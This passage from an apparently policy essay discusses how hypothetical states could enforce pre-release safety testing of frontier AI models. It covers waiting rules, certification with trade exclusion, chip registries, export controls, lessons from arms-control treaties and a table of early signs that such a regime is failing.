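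Some developers accept delay without the threat of a penalty. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained advanced model to help improve later ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company in a race might well accept a short delay alone, and a longer one if its rivals have to wait too.

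Amodei also proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and giving evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access would be the best inspectors for Castria, since they could see whether a test got shorter as a launch approached. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and releasing frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited.

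Castria's government can enforce all this but may choose not to. Before it enforces anything, it has to make its own rules clear. In July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still uncertain how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. A developer can't plan a launch around rules this unclear, and a regulator would struggle to prove that anyone had broken them.

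If the rules are clear and Castria still does not enforce them, its neighbours have few good options, because a powerful state can absorb most penalties and retaliate. Belmora and its partners can still apply their waiting rule to Castria's developer without any decision by Castria. This is unlikely to change Castria's domestic policy, but it may get the model tested.

A deal between rival hosts could achieve more. If Castria fears that a developer in another country will overtake its own, it may require testing once the other country does too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The threat gives China a reason to agree only if its leaders believe the pressure would stop once they agreed.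 They might also respond by speeding up China's own chip production, which would leave the United States with less to threaten.

### Designs that combine help with exclusion

Trager and colleagues give the most complete published design for applying a norm like this across many countries. Their International AI Organization would certify governments by checking whether they had adopted the minimum standards and could enforce them, much as aviation inspectors assess national regulators rather than airlines. Each country's own regulator would oversee the companies, so governments would not have to show their developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

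Certified countries would refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. After a transition period, a country might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Under this rule, if Belmora kept buying these products from an uncertified Castria, Belmora would lose its certificate. This would counter the usual temptation for each government to leave the cost of sanctions to others.

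The rule is clever, but it could drive members out of the group. If Castria produces most of the best models, Belmora may give up its certificate rather than lose access to them. Once a few countries do this, the certificate is worth less to the rest. The organisation could avoid this problem by waiting to adopt the rule until its members make up a large enough market. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and adding members over time.

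They also cite the review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements with a trade component work better. But that result concerned treaties whose subject was trade and finance, so it is little evidence that adding trade limits to an AI safety treaty would help.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would rely on chips instead of imports. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor them, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that fail. He takes this from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. The agreement would develop in four phases:

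1. Every advanced chip gets an identity number, and sellers record each transfer in a registry.
2. Auditors check a random sample, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm where a chip is.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency's system.

Only the last phase punishes anyone. The others make the punishment possible, and would be useful even if governments never got that far.

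*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar tools for a more drastic purpose, a "pause button" that could stop any training run above a set size. The plan relies mainly on restrictions such as export controls and production quotas. A government like Ardenia's, which owns few chips and wants more, would see little benefit in it.

Older security agreements show how such designs can fail. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five of them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it by running a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. Western governments learned the programme's extent from two scientists who defected. The IAEA does carry out inspections, but an opposition group was the one to reveal Iran's hidden nuclear work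 in 2002. So the AI norm should protect employees who report a skipped test, whatever powers its inspectors have.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger powers. Any member can request an inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the other can't refuse. Yet Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council and the case remained largely unresolved. As in Myanmar and Belarus, exclusion had little effect on a government with a powerful ally.

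Iran's later experience shows that a government can withdraw a reward even when the recipient complies. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the limits. If Castria alone controls the reward, Ardenia and Belmora have reason to doubt that it will last. Several governments should therefore supply it under a contract that sets out when they may stop.

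### Chips as the reward

Advanced chips make an attractive reward because few companies produce them and they go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. Governments' ability to use chips as a reward depends mostly on American export rules, which currently serve a different purpose.

In January 2025 the Biden administration came closer to a conditional offer with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would have favoured granting licences for many countries until each reached a set quantity of chips, and refused them after that. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The US government never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it on 19 November 2026.

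Under the replacement, an exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this to the risk that chips will be diverted.

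None of these conditions concerns AI safety. A country could test every model and report every incident and still get no more chips. In January, the US government required independent testing for certain chip sales to China, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but the tests measure the chips' performance, not the safety of the models they run.

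The export control system would suit a safety norm quite well, though. Exporters already have to find out who uses a foreign data centre, and The Vanguard USA reports that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The US government could add safety conditions to the export licences. Belmora might then get quicker approval for a data centre if its operator agreed to report incidents and let inspectors in. Ardenia's institute needs only 64 chips for eight weeks, so a grant to rent them would help it more than a licence to import thousands.

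People disagree about whether withholding chips makes AI safer. Amodei wants tighter export controls on China because he thinks a larger American lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely by Chinese researchers, argues that export controls make countries less willing and less able to cooperate on safety. Both effects are plausible. A lead may reduce the pressure on the company that has it, but a country that can't get chips whatever it does has no reason to accept inspections in return for them. Under Belfield's agreement, an excluded country would at least know what it must do to buy chips again.

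Smuggling weakens the penalty but does not make it useless. Gomes cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 after it had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious laboratory but few compared with the number in the largest data centres. Gomes worries more broadly that people who lose legal access will move to places that nobody monitors. He expects subsidised computing power in monitored data centres to keep more of them where auditors can see what they do, and it would also suit Ardenia. But he argues for a different approach, in which models circulate widely and the safeguards are in the chips that run them.

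Better algorithms will probably reduce the value of chips as a reward more than smuggling does. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Withholding chips can therefore delay a dangerous model but not prevent it, and the group should use the delay to prepare its defences.

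### Models and shared benefits

Governments could also offer access to AI models. Ho and colleagues describe a partnership of governments and companies that would obtain advanced AI and share it with countries that accept stricter regulation. They warn that the most useful models may also be the most dangerous to share, and that many countries lack the schools, networks and local businesses to benefit from them.

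The 18-day shutdown in June is another problem, because a health minister would be unwise to build a hospital system around a model that a foreign government can switch off. The offer would be more attractive with a notice period and a backup from a second supplier.

Some benefits are easier to share safely. Wasil and colleagues point out that the bodies that police nuclear and chemical weapons also help their members use nuclear energy and chemistry peacefully. For AI, members could receive early repairs for software flaws that a new model has found. Ardenia's power company could install a repair without Ardenia's government having the model. This reward costs little to provide, and a member that drops out loses it at once. However, the group should never withhold a repair for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, because the attacks could spread from Ardenia to everyone else.

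### Early signs that the design is failing

The group should review its records every six months, since a new generation of models may come out before a yearly report does. It should also agree in advance how to respond to a bad result, because otherwise a donor can keep saying that an institute that does no real work needs more time.

| Early sign | Likely problem | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
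| Ardenia's testers leave within a year | Pay is too low, or their work has no influence | Raise pay, and ask which warnings officials acted on |
| One donor provides more than half the money | The programme depends on one election | Find other donors or collect several years' money in advance |
| Test results reach Belmora after the release | Access exists only on paper | Start the waiting rule |
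| Tests get shorter when a rival is about to launch | The penalty is smaller than the gain | Lengthen the suspension or increase the chance of detection |
| Developers report fewer incidents, but outsiders find as many as before | Honest reporting has become costly | Penalise late and missing reports, not the report itself |
| Every powerful country passes inspection and only poor ones fail | Politics decides the results | Publish the evidence and let outsiders repeat some of the checks |
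| Developers launch first in countries outside the group | The group's market is too small | Add members before adding penalties |
| Members ask for exemptions from the trade limits | Exclusion costs them more than they expected | Narrow the limits to the most dangerous models |
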